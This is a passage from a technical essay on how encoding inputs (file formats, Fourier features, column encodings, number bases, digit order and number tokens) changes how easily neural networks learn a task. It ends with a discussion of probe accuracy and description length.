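The TIFF header works as a control. It adds about 140 bytes that are irrelevant to what the photograph shows, and accuracy changes by only 0.3 points. Storing one colour at a time only reorders the bytes, but it lowers accuracy by 2.4 points. The reordering would not affect a fully connected network, but it affects ByteFormer because the model's first step after looking up the bytes is to combine 32 neighbouring ones.

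Horton and colleagues chose to process 32 bytes at a time because that worked well on TIFF files, and their JPEG results show how much such a choice can distort a comparison. At that setting, accuracy was 60.86% on lightly compressed JPEGs and 31.80% on heavily compressed ones, a gap of 29 points. After they tried smaller settings for each, accuracy rose to 65.92% and 62.52%, a gap of 3 points. Most of the apparent harm from heavy compression came from using a setting that suited longer files. PNG kept the TIFF setting, so its lower accuracy may also be partly due to tuning.

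Even with tuning, JPEG did much worse than TIFF. *Transformers from Compressed Representations* (2025), which trains transformers on the bytes of MP3 files, attributes the difficulty of JPEG to its non-linear encoding and variable length. JPEG also discards some information, so the comparison with TIFF does not isolate the effect of encoding.

### One signal on curves with more petals

Frequency is a natural measure of complexity for a signal such as a sound wave. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network on sums of sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the low frequencies first, even when the high ones had up to ten times the amplitude. They call this tendency *spectral bias*.

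They then kept the signal fixed and changed its encoding. The signal was a function of a number z between 0 and 1, with frequencies from 20 to 200, and the network received z as a point in the plane:

γ(z) = R(z) · (cos 2πz, sin 2πz), where R(z) = 1 + ½ sin(2πLz)

The points lie on a circle when L = 0 and on a flower-shaped curve with L petals when L is larger. The input always has two coordinates, and its distance from the origin stays between 0.5 and 1.5, so dimension and scale hardly change.

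With more petals, the network learned the high frequencies sooner and its error fell faster. In a second version, the network only had to classify points by whether a single sine wave was above a threshold. Its accuracy at a given frequency also rose with the number of petals.

This is because the petals stretch the signal out. The circle has a length of about 6.3, and the curve with 20 petals has a length of about 41. A wave with 200 cycles along the curve has an average wavelength of 0.03 on the circle and 0.2 on the petals. To fit it, the network must learn a function that changes rapidly across the plane for the circle, but much more slowly for the petals. Rahaman and colleagues use the derivative of γ to show that, in general, the faster the encoded point moves as z increases, the higher the frequency in z that a given frequency in the plane can produce.

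Measured in z, the spectral bias has weakened. Measured in the plane, the network still prefers low frequencies.

A network can also learn such an encoding. *Addressing Spectral Bias of Deep Neural Networks by Multi-Grade Deep Learning* (2024) used the petal curves with frequencies twice as high and trained networks in stages, each building on the functions learned earlier. Each stage only had to learn a low-frequency function, and composing these functions produced the high frequencies.

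### Fourier features

Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, chose an encoding specifically to make high frequencies easy. Instead of a position v between 0 and 1, the network receives a list of waves evaluated at v:

φ(v) = (a₁ cos 2πv, a₁ sin 2πv, a₂ cos 4πv, a₂ sin 4πv, …)

The experimenter picks the weights a₁, a₂ and so on. By the formula for the cosine of a difference, the inner product of two encoded positions is

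φ(v) · φ(v′) = Σⱼ aⱼ² cos(2πj(v − v′))

This depends only on the distance between the positions, so the learner treats every part of the signal alike.

Take this inner product as the kernel of a linear learner with N evenly spaced training points. Summing over those points shows that a sine wave of frequency m is an eigenvector of the kernel matrix with eigenvalue Naₘ²/2, for any m below N/2 that the encoding includes. The sum of the wave's squared values is N/2, so its squared kernel norm is

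yᵀK⁻¹y = (N/2) / (Naₘ²/2) = 1/aₘ²

The encoding therefore sets the complexity of each frequency directly. If aⱼ = 1/jᵖ, the squared norm is m²ᵖ.

| Frequency of the target | p = 0 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 256 |
| 16 | 1 | 256 | 65,536 |

The eigenvalue also determines the speed of learning. The remaining error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where t is the number of training steps. The linear learner therefore takes 256 times as long to learn frequency 16 as frequency 1 when p = 1, and learns both equally fast when p = 0.

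A very wide network applies its own kernel on top of the encoding's kernel. The combined kernel still depends only on v − v′, so sine waves remain its eigenvectors on evenly spaced points. Tancik and colleagues found that the network also spreads the influence of each frequency in the encoding to nearby frequencies, and deeper networks spread it further. If the network receives v itself, its kernel's eigenvalues fall so quickly with frequency that it practically never learns fine detail.

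However, if the encoding includes every frequency that a grid of points can carry, all with equal weight, any two different grid points have a similarity close to zero. This is nearly a one-hot encoding, so the learner fits the training points but generalises badly. Tancik and colleagues saw this trade-off when they trained networks on 32 points of a random signal. Giving more weight to high frequencies always lowered the training error, but the test error was lowest at p = 1, where the encoding's amplitudes fell off as 1/frequency, as the signal's did.

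They also tested the idea on real pictures, giving a network the positions and colours of a quarter of an image's pixels and having it predict the rest.

| Input | Photographs (dB) | Images of text (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel position itself | 19.32 | 18.40 |
| Position wrapped around a circle | 21.71 | 20.48 |
| Waves along the two axes | 24.95 | 27.57 |
| Waves in random directions | 25.57 | 30.47 |

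These scores are in decibels, so a score 10 higher means a tenth of the squared error. Random waves cut the squared error to roughly a quarter on photographs and a sixteenth on text, which has sharper edges. The encodings compared differ in dimension, because the mapping with 256 random waves turns two inputs into 512. But a large number of inputs isn't enough by itself, since the networks underfitted when the frequencies were too low and overfitted when they were too high.

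The spread of the random frequencies mattered far more than the shape of their distribution, so the spread is the setting to tune. Training the frequencies along with the network didn't help, since they barely moved from their starting values.

### Rotating the columns of a table

A table might have one row per customer and columns for age, income and number of purchases. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared neural networks with ensembles of decision trees on 45 tabular data sets. The tree ensembles performed better on training sets of up to 10,000 rows, even after about 400 tuning runs per data set.

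To find out why, they applied random rotations to the columns, which mixes them without losing any information. The neural networks then did better than the trees, reversing the original order. The accuracy of their ResNet, here a fully connected network with extra connections that skip layers, stayed the same, as expected from its rotation symmetry. The trees and a transformer that embeds each column separately got worse. The ResNet's unchanged accuracy serves as a control, showing that the rotation itself did not damage the data.

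A decision tree splits on one column at a time, for example on whether age is above 40. Rotating age and income by 45 degrees turns the boundary at 40 into a diagonal line, which the tree has to approximate in steps, using many splits.

Grinsztajn and colleagues rescaled each column to a Gaussian distribution before rotating the data. If they had rescaled after the rotation, the ResNet's new inputs would no longer have been just a rotated copy of its old ones, and the control would have failed.

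Many columns in real tables are irrelevant, which is a problem for rotation-invariant learners. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite a theorem by Andrew Ng that the number of examples such a learner needs, in the worst case, grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. Consistent with this, they found that adding irrelevant columns hurt fully connected networks more than the other models, and that removing the less important half of the columns before rotating made rotation less harmful to the trees.

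*TabPFN* (2022) repeated the rotation test with other models. LightGBM, a tree-based method, lost most of its accuracy, and a fully connected network was unaffected. TabPFN, a transformer for small tables, did only slightly worse.

Trees need a different control. Taking the logarithm of every income would affect a neural network, but it leaves a tree's possible splits of the training data unchanged, because a tree uses only the order of the values in a column.

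### Encoding one column at a time

Gorishniy, Rubachev and Babenko (2022), in *On Embeddings for Numerical Features in Tabular Deep Learning*, improved neural networks on tables by giving each column its own encoding. One method, *piecewise linear encoding*, divides the column's range into bins. A bin entirely below the value gets a 1, a bin above it gets a 0, and the bin containing it gets the fraction of its width that lies below the value. With bin edges at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, the number 25 becomes (1, 1, 0.5, 0).

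This is a continuous version of sorted encoding. A linear function of the four numbers can change slope at every bin edge, so a target that rises until 20 and then falls becomes linear in the encoding. Replacing the fraction with a 1 gives an ordinary sorted encoding of the bins, which loses information because 21 and 25 both become (1, 1, 1, 0). On one data set, this replacement lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 81.5%, compared with 79% for always guessing the more common label. On most of the others, it made little difference.

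The second method feeds each column through sine and cosine waves, like Fourier features, except that training adjusts the frequencies. The spread of their starting values was again an important setting to tune. With two more simple layers on top, this encoding improved a plain fully connected network's average rank across eleven data sets from 8.5 to 3.0, compared with 3.6 for CatBoost, a leading tree-based method. Most of the data sets favour trees, so encoding seems to account for much of the gap between the two kinds of model.

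Some of the gain may come from breaking the rotation symmetry, regardless of the encoding used. Grinsztajn and colleagues suggested this because very different encodings all seemed to help. A result from Gorishniy and colleagues supports the idea. They gave each column its own linear layer before the network. This adds no new functions, because the network's first layer could absorb it, but it tended to improve results slightly. With the added layer, each column is multiplied by two weights in a row, much as in the "spindly" network of Warmuth and colleagues, which favours functions of a few columns.

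These comparisons show how hard it is to change only the encoding:

- **Scale.** On one data set, a plain network's error was 13.1 with unscaled columns, 5.9 after standard scaling and 5.7 after a rescaling based on ranks. But Gorishniy and colleagues had tuned the hyperparameters for the rank-based version and reused them for the others, so the gap between the best and the worst is probably too large.
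- **Size.** The tuned networks differed widely. On one data set, the network with a simple learned encoding had 1,931 times as many parameters as the plain one, though training took only 1.5 times as long.
- **Labels.** One version of piecewise linear encoding places the edges of the bins by fitting a small decision tree to the training labels. The encoding then contains part of the solution, and a complexity score computed afterwards leaves out the work that the tree did.

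An encoding that helps one learner may not help another. Gorishniy and colleagues added the waves to XGBoost, another tree-based method, and found no benefit on the three data sets they tried.

In *From Uniform to Learned Knots*, Kumar, Thielmann and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison with three fixed types of network. They tested two kinds of scaling, piecewise linear encoding and three families of *splines*, which are smooth curves made by joining polynomials. They computed the fixed joining points from the training rows alone. Piecewise linear encoding was the most reliable choice for classification. For predicting numbers, no method was best overall, and the gains were generally larger for the two fully connected networks than for the transformer.

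Two of the spline families, B-splines and M-splines, contain the same curves multiplied by different constants when they use the same joining points. Any difference between them is then an effect of scale.

### When the usual simplicity bias is a poor fit

Changing the activation function can also change which functions a network tends to learn, without re-encoding the inputs. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learned new activation functions for particular tasks. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation, and an outer loop adjusted the activation to improve results on held-out data. For image classification, starting from ReLU led to an activation very close to GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that is already standard. Accuracy hardly changed, so the usual bias towards simple functions suits that task.

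It worked less well on tables, on modular arithmetic, and when predicting a number instead of a class. On these tasks, the learned activations gave better results or faster learning, and the improvement generally came with more complex functions. One comparison changed only the label format. Networks identified the digit in an image either by choosing one of ten classes or by outputting the digit as a single number. Accuracy was clearly lower with the single number, and the learned activations helped much only with that format.

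For tables, changing the encoding can have the same effect, as Teney and colleagues show. In one version, they learned a separate function for each column, applied it to the raw value and passed the result to a standard network, so the learned functions acted as an encoding. This worked better than learned activations inside the network and sometimes beat decision trees. It also keeps the number of inputs fixed, so the benefit can't come from a longer input. As with the label-based bins, though, the encoding contains information from the labels.

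Encoding should also help with remainders. To add a and b modulo p, Teney and colleagues gave the network one-hot inputs, and it learned about ten times faster with an activation shaped like a sine wave, whose frequency changed with p. Suppose each number is instead a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(2πa/p) and sin(2πa/p). Then

cos(2π(a + b)/p) = cos(2πa/p) cos(2πb/p) − sin(2πa/p) sin(2πb/p)

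and the sine of the sum has a similar formula, so the answer's position on the circle is a function of degree 2. An experimenter has to know p to choose this encoding, just as the outer loop had to discover it.

Two experiments show that changing the encoding can also fail. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) replaced one-hot inputs with a compact code made of remainders, and both neural networks and kernel learners performed poorly on several arithmetic tasks. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) compared inputs encoded as fixed points on a circle with learned encodings on 39 tasks. Learning the encoding changed which tasks the network could represent, but the task ab, the product of the two inputs, failed under every encoding tried.

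Unlike an activation inside the network, an encoding that treats each input column separately cannot act on mixtures of columns. Without such a restriction the question becomes trivial, because an encoding could append the correct label to every example. This encoding would be lossless and would reduce any task to copying one coordinate.

Learned activations can also change which of two cues a network uses. Teney and colleagues trained networks on pairs of images, a handwritten digit next to a small photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. With ReLU, the network relied on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. An activation learned for the purpose shifted the network towards the photograph, although with enough training it drifted back towards the simpler cue. An easy re-encoding experiment would be to divide the digit's pixel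 values by 10, which ought to have a similar effect because the network would learn from them more slowly.

Whether the improved networks have escaped the simplicity bias depends on the encoding in which complexity is measured. Teney and colleagues measure complexity by following the output along straight lines between training inputs and adding up its rises and falls. Suppose a learned column function turns x into u = sin(20πx), and the network outputs u. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises and falls by a total of 40. As u goes from −1 to 1, the output rises by 2, and the network after the encoding has learned a straight line.

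## Choosing how to write numbers for a network

Arithmetic is the cleanest setting for studying encoding, because researchers know the right answer for every input and can write the same number in base 2, 10 or 24 without losing information. Most of the experiments below use small transformers trained from scratch on a single task. In the studies that compare bases, each digit is usually one token and the network writes its answer in the same base as the input, so changing the base changes how both the input and the output are encoded. These networks have to answer immediately, whereas current frontier models can write out intermediate steps or run a program, so the small networks' failures are not evidence of what frontier models can or can't do.

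### Greatest common divisors

*Learning the greatest common divisor* (Charton, 2023) trained four-layer transformers to find the largest number that divides two integers, each up to a million. The best network was right on 94.7% of random pairs written in base 30 and 61.3% of those written in base 31. A network can score about 61% by always answering 1, because about 61% of random pairs have no common divisor above 1. Network size made almost no difference to accuracy, which in base 30 was 93.3% with under 300,000 parameters and 93.4% with 714 million, and in base 31 was 61% at every size.

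In base 30, a number is divisible by 2, 3 or 5 exactly when its last digit is. In base 31, which is prime, the last digit shows only whether the number is divisible by 31. The networks learned the divisors they could test from the last digit or two, and answered with the largest of these that divided both numbers. When the correct answer was 15, networks using base 10 answered 5, because they had learned 2 and 5 but not 3, and networks using base 2 answered 1.

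With longer training, networks using large bases sometimes learned a small prime that does not divide the base. One base-1000 network made no visible progress for 100 epochs of 300,000 examples each. Its accuracy on pairs with greatest common divisor 3 then rose from 0.2% to 93% within five epochs.

The choice of training examples mattered as much as the base. Numbers drawn evenly from 1 to a million are nearly all large. When Charton made one-digit numbers as common as six-digit ones, the number of divisors up to 100 that the network got right rose from 2 to 44 in base 31 and from 13 to 48 in base 10. So the task was still learnable in base 31, though harder to learn from evenly drawn numbers.

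### A long Collatz step

The Collatz sequence replaces an even number n with n/2 and an odd number with (3n + 1)/2, over and over. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained networks to jump several steps ahead. Their *long Collatz step* starts from an odd number, applies (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, then halves until the result is odd again. Starting from 7, this gives 7 → 11 → 17 → 26 → 13, which is three steps up and one step down. With k steps up and k′ steps down, the result is

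κ(n) = [(3/2)^k · (n + 1) − 1] / 2^k′

The formula is easy to apply to anyone who knows k and k′. Both depend on how n ends in binary:

1. A step up turns n + 1 into 3(n + 1)/2, which removes one factor of 2. The steps up continue until no factor of 2 is left, so k is the number of times 2 divides n + 1. This equals the number of ones at the end of n in binary, because adding 1 turns exactly those ones into zeros.
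2. Write n + 1 = 2^k · m, with m odd. After the steps up, the number is 3^k · m − 1, and k′ is the number of times 2 divides it.
3. Whether 2^j divides 3^k · m − 1 depends only on the last j binary digits of m. Finding k′ therefore takes the last k′ + 1 digits of m, which means the last k + k′ + 1 digits of n.

For 7, the last five binary digits are 00111, and every number with this ending has k = 3 and k′ = 1.

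Charton and Narayanan trained 56 transformers, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million examples each, using numbers up to a trillion. Accuracy was 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32, but 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3. It was at least 81% in every even base, while base 33 was the only odd base above 83%.

Even bases have an advantage because a number's last digits determine its last binary digits. In base 32, each digit stands for exactly five binary digits. In an odd base, as in Gray code, you need every digit to tell whether a number is odd.

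More surprisingly, all 56 networks learned the same things in the same order. Accuracy rose in jumps to the same levels in every base. At each level, a network was right on more than 95% of numbers with certain binary endings and less than 1% of all others.

| Binary ending | Steps up | Steps down | Share of odd numbers | Total accuracy once learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 25% |
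| 1011 | 2 | 1 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 1101 | 1 | 2 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 00111 | 3 | 1 | 6.25% | 56.25% |

By the end of training, the base-3 network had learned only the first row, and the base-11 network the first two. The networks for eight odd bases stopped after the fourth row. The networks for bases 15 and 17 both reached about 81%, and their answers differed on only about 2% of the same 100,000 test numbers.

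The base determined how much a network learned, but not the order in which it learned. That order does not establish a ranking of simplicity that holds in every encoding, because the task itself involves binary, repeatedly dividing by 2 whatever base the network reads. The order could also reflect frequency, because an ending that needs one more binary digit is half as common. Charton and Narayanan tried making large values of k more common in training, but the odd-base networks then learned almost nothing, so the experiment could not show whether simplicity or frequency sets the order.

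Nobody knows how the odd-base networks find the binary endings. They might first convert the number to binary, so Charton and Narayanan tested whether networks could learn to convert between bases. Only 8 of 108 networks reached 98% accuracy, and these converted base 4 to bases 2, 8 and 32, or base 12 to base 24. Charton and Narayanan conclude that base conversion is too hard to be the explanation. This is convincing evidence against a full conversion, but a network could still work out the last few binary digits without being able to write all forty, and the order of learning suggests that it does.

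The encoding also affected the networks' mistakes. Most wrong answers came from the right formula with the wrong k or k′. In odd bases, about 70% of wrong answers were exactly 2, 4, 8 or another small power of 2 times the correct one, as if the network had stopped halving too soon. These answers are even, although the correct answer is always odd. In an even base, the last digit shows whether a number is odd, and the networks had learned to end their answers with an odd digit. In base 26, they usually made the same halving mistake but missed the exact multiple by a small odd number, most often 1, 13 or 169.

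When asked only for k and k′, networks using bases 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 got both completely right. Most odd-base networks had done much better on the full task, which looks harder because it includes the calculation, but here they never got past 25%, which they reached by always answering 1 and 1. Charton and Narayanan suspect that networks get stuck giving this answer because it gets at least one of the two numbers right 75% of the time and small changes to the network bring little improvement. A complexity measure based only on the function would not capture this effect.

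### Carries in a single Collatz step

The best bases are different for a single Collatz step, which turns an even n into n/2 and an odd n into 3n + 1. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers to compute this step and measured how many different training integers they needed in each base. With too few, the networks fitted their training set early but took tens of thousands more training steps to get new integers right, or never did.

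All six bases in the main experiment were even. In an even base, each digit of n/2 depends on just two neighbouring digits of n, so any difference between the bases should come from 3n + 1. Computing 3n + 1 in base b goes from right to left, starting with a carry of 1. At each digit d with incoming carry c, 3d + c is divided by b. The remainder is the new digit, and the quotient is the next carry.

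Take n = 173, which is 445 in base 6 and 255 in base 8.

| Base | Digit, from the right | Carry in | 3d + c | Written | Carry out | Carry out if the carry in were 0, 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 2 | 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 2 | 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 2 | 1, 2, 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 17 | 1 | 2 | 1, 2, 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

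The last carry becomes the leading digit, so the answer, 520, is 2224 in base 6 and 1010 in base 8. In base 6, the carry out never depends on the carry in. In base 8, it does when the digit is 5 or 2, so a change in the last digit can affect the digits all the way to the first. For example, replacing 173 with 170 changes only the last digit of n in both bases, and although the task would halve 170, computing 3n + 1 for it shows how the carries differ. The result falls from 520 to 511, which changes only the last two digits in base 6, from 2224 to 2211, but turns 1010 into 777 in base 8.

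The *carry measure* expresses this as one number for each base. For a digit d drawn at random, each incoming carry c gives a probability distribution over the outgoing carry. The carry measure is the largest difference between any two of these distributions, where the difference is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In base 8, the outgoing carries 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 2/8 if the incoming carry is 0, and 2/8, 3/8 and 3/8 if it is 2. The difference is ½(1/8 + 0 + 1/8) = 1/8, and no other pair gives more. In base 6 the distributions are identical, so the measure is 0. The same is true of every base 3m, because dividing 3d + c by 3m gives the same whole-number quotient as dividing d by m, whether c is 0, 1 or 2.

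The networks needed these numbers of training integers to get 90% of new integers right, with two random seeds per base:

| Base | Carry measure | Digits in 200,000 | Training integers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 7 | 417 and 402 |
| 12 | 0 | 5 | 1,764 and 1,638 |
| 24 | 0 | 4 | 2,047 and 2,003 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 5 | 5,115 and 5,812 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 6 | 5,934 and 6,523 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 18 | 7,451 and 7,207 |

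Before training, Gomezjurado Gonzalez wrote down three comparisons to test whether some bases are easier because of carries or because their inputs are shorter, and all three favoured carries. Base 6 needed about one-fifteenth as many integers as base 8, despite its longer inputs. Base 6 also did better than base 16, and so did base 12, whose inputs are as long as base 16's.

To check whether multiples of 3 are good bases for some reason other than carries, Gomezjurado Gonzalez changed 3n + 1 to 5n + 1, which makes the carry measure zero for multiples of 5 instead. The easy bases changed as predicted. Base 10 needed about 470 integers and base 20 about 2,000, while base 6 went from about 410 to about 10,000. This is strong evidence that the carries matter, because base 6 went from easiest to among the hardest when only the multiplier changed.

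Base 6 also kept its advantage over base 8 in a different kind of transformer and in networks with a quarter or four times as many parameters. When the task was to divide by 3 and drop the remainder, bases 6 and 12 again needed several times fewer integers than the others.

The carry measure does not explain all the results. Base 24 needed about five times as many integers as base 6, although both have a measure of zero. Gomezjurado Gonzalez noticed that bases with more digit symbols needed more integers, perhaps because there are more input patterns to cover, but had not predicted this in advance. In the division task, the measure separated the easy bases from the hard ones but ranked the hard ones in the wrong order. The experiments also used only two seeds per base, though the results agreed closely.

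Given enough integers, the network reached almost perfect accuracy in every base, so the encoding here affected how much data it needed but not what it could eventually learn. The best bases also differed between the two Collatz studies. Base 8 was among the best for the long step, where access to the binary digits helps, but it needed far more data than base 6 for a single step, where carries matter more.

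### Digit order and written form

When people add on paper, they work from right to left, and each digit of the answer depends on two digits and a carry. A language model writes from left to right, so it must start with the leading digit, which can depend on every digit of both numbers. For example, 555 + 444 is 999, but 555 + 445 is 1000. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters to add numbers of up to three digits. With answers in the normal order, accuracy levelled off just above 85%, even with 10,000 examples. With the answers reversed, so that the sum of 128 and 367 is written as 594 instead of 495, accuracy rose sharply to nearly 100% at around 2,500 examples.

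The reversed examples also had a dollar sign at each end, which the plain ones lacked. Lee and colleagues had found that padding numbers to a fixed length helped in both formats and that a single symbol could replace the padding, so the dollar signs may explain some of the gap.

Reversal also may not always help, and where it does, the reason may not be that it teaches the network the method people use on paper. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that small transformers adding four numbers learned the higher digits before the lower ones, whether they wrote the answer in normal or reverse order. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, found almost no difference between the two orders when they trained T5, a language model already trained on text, on plenty of additions of up to 60 digits. When they trained it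 on up to 50 digits and tested it on 60, the normal order was better. A version with 220 million parameters got 86% of additions right in the normal order and none in reverse.

Nogueira and colleagues also compared several ways of writing the numbers themselves, using only 1,000 training examples.

| How 832 is written | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| 832 | Zero from 5 digits upwards |
| 8 3 2 | Falls with length, reaching zero at 15 digits |
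| eight hundred thirty-two | 40–60% from 5 to 15 digits |
| 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 | Close to 100% up to 15 digits |

The plain form does badly partly because T5 splits numbers irregularly. It might split 132 into 1 and 32, but 232 into 23 and 2. The labels in the last row add no information, because anyone can work out a digit's place by counting. But they save the network from counting, much as sorting a list of bits beforehand saves some of the computation needed to find the majority.

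With 10 million examples of 30-digit addition, almost every form exceeded 99.9% accuracy, and the plain form reached 97.9%. As with the single Collatz step, a better encoding mainly reduced the training data needed. Pretraining on text did too, even for unfamiliar encodings. With 1,000 examples of addition in base 19, which is unlikely to have appeared much in its pretraining text, the pretrained T5 reached 97.6%, while a network trained from scratch got nothing right.

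### Number tokens in language models

How a language model's designers choose to split numbers into tokens affects what the model has to compute. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early versions of Llama use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. To answer 347 + 231, a model with three-digit tokens has to produce 578 in one step, while a model with single-digit tokens can produce the 5 first and the other digits in later steps. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) concludes that the two kinds of model learn "fundamentally different arithmetic tasks".

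Three-digit tokens cause problems when a number's length isn't a multiple of three. GPT-5 splits numbers from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several models pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the sum. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. When Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned the two numbers, it was most often off by three digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appears to use single-digit tokens, was usually off by one. Models with single-digit tokens made more of these mistakes overall, so longer tokens may help if they are all the same length.

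Many of the other errors were carry mistakes in columns that added up to 9 or 10, where a difference of one decides whether there is a carry. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro with permission to run code, which did much better. These results therefore describe how older models added without tools and are a poor guide to the frontier models of late 2026.

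A user can sometimes change the split by adding commas, as in 1,234,567, where they group the digits in threes from the right. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that some models did as well or better with correctly placed commas, though Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently worse with formatted numbers.

A transformer has to learn from text which numbers end in the same digit, because renaming tokens makes no difference to it. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the learned vectors for the tokens 0 to 999 in a wide range of language models. In every model, the vectors contained patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. A count of how often each number appears in the text also contains these patterns, presumably because people like round numbers.

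These patterns don't guarantee that a model has learned the last digit in a usable form. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM on the same text, and both learned the repeating patterns. A linear classifier could usually read a number's last digit from the transformer's vectors, but did no better than chance with the LSTM's. When they replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies, the transformer still had the patterns, but the classifier did no better than chance on its vectors either. The transformer must therefore learn the last digit from how people use numbers in context, which means its preference for base ten comes from the people who wrote the text.

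Another option is to give every number a single token, with a vector computed from its value. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) analyses an encoding whose components are the number's positions on several circles, each with a different frequency. Addition is easy, as it is with remainders on a single circle. Each component of the sum depends only on the same component of the two inputs, so there are no carries.

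Multiplication is much harder in this encoding because each component of the product depends on many components of both inputs. Kreitner and colleagues prove this by counting. Suppose there are a million possible inputs and each component can take only ten distinguishable values. Five components can distinguish at most 100,000 inputs, so a network using only five would treat some numbers as identical even though they give different products. It therefore needs at least six components from each input to compute a single component of the product.

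Kreitner and colleagues found that 2025 frontier models added numbers of up to 15 significant digits almost perfectly, but did well on multiplication and division only with long written reasoning, often thousands of tokens for a single calculation. Their encoding gives each number one token built from the sign, exponent and fraction bits of its floating-point representation. With these tokens, small language models learned basic arithmetic, including multiplication, almost perfectly.

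## Measuring complexity from a network's learned features

Each inner layer of a trained network encodes the input as a vector, called the network's *learned features* at that layer. The layers above usually receive only this vector. A task that is complex in terms of pixels or digits may need only a weighted sum of these features.

### Every layer is an encoding

Parity on three bits has degree 3. A network can compute it with three hidden ReLU units. If s is the number of ones in the input, let the units output

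h₁ = ReLU(s), h₂ = ReLU(s − 1), h₃ = ReLU(s − 2)

| Ones in the input | Features | h₁ − 2h₂ + 2h₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 1 |

The last column is a linear function of the features, so parity has degree 1 in this encoding. Like sorting the bits, the hidden layer does the hard part of the computation and keeps only the number of ones.

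Most classifiers end in a linear layer, so any task they have learned is simple in terms of their last hidden features. Estimating the task's complexity from those features is therefore circular, because a low estimate shows that training worked. A network that had memorised random labels would give an equally low estimate on its training inputs. The features are more informative about tasks the network was not trained on, such as grammar for a language model, but even then the result depends heavily on the measurement method.

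### Probe accuracy and description length

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some label from a network's frozen features. A probe's accuracy does not always show how much the features simplify a task, because a large probe can learn the task even when they help little. Voita and Titov (2020) demonstrate this in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* with ELMo, a 2018 language model. The real task was to label each word's part of speech. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. With features from ELMo's lowest layer, the probe scored 93.7% on the real task and 96.3% on the control task.

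Voita and Titov measure description length instead. In their setup, a sender knows the labels and a receiver has only the features. The sender and receiver agree on a probe, a random seed and a training method.

1. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels at log₂K bits each, where K is the number of classes.
2. Both sides train the probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block of labels. A label to which the probe gives probability ½ costs 1 bit, and one with probability ⅛ costs 3.
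4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has all the labels.

The total is

L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | features)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. This is an *online* or *prequential* code. The receiver ends up with the trained probe as well as the labels, so the total includes the cost of learning the probe. A second version sends the probe's weights explicitly:

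L = KL(β‖α) − E Σ log₂ p(y | x)

Here α is a distribution over weights that both sides agree on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and the average E is over weights drawn from β. KL(β‖α) measures how far β has moved from α, and it is the number of bits spent on the weights. The two versions gave similar results. These are the online ones, in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Part of speech: accuracy | Part of speech: length | Random labels: accuracy | Random labels: length |
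|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 173 | 96.3% | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 96 | 91.9% | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 115 | 89.4% | 717 |

A uniform code, which uses no features, would need about 5,100. Description length separates the real task from the random one in every layer. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings for layer 0. Accuracy was wrong in eight of them and description length in none.

The table also compares three encodings of the same words. Part of speech is simplest in layer 1, where the features reflect a word's context. The random labels are simplest in layer 0, where each word always has the same vector. As with binary and Gray code, the encoding that simplifies one task complicates the other.

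### Information that a limited predictor can use

The mutual information between features and labels is the number of bits that the features reveal about a label to a predictor with unlimited computing power. No lossless re-encoding can change it, so it can't show that one encoding makes a task easier than another. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the predictor to a family V, such as all linear classifiers:

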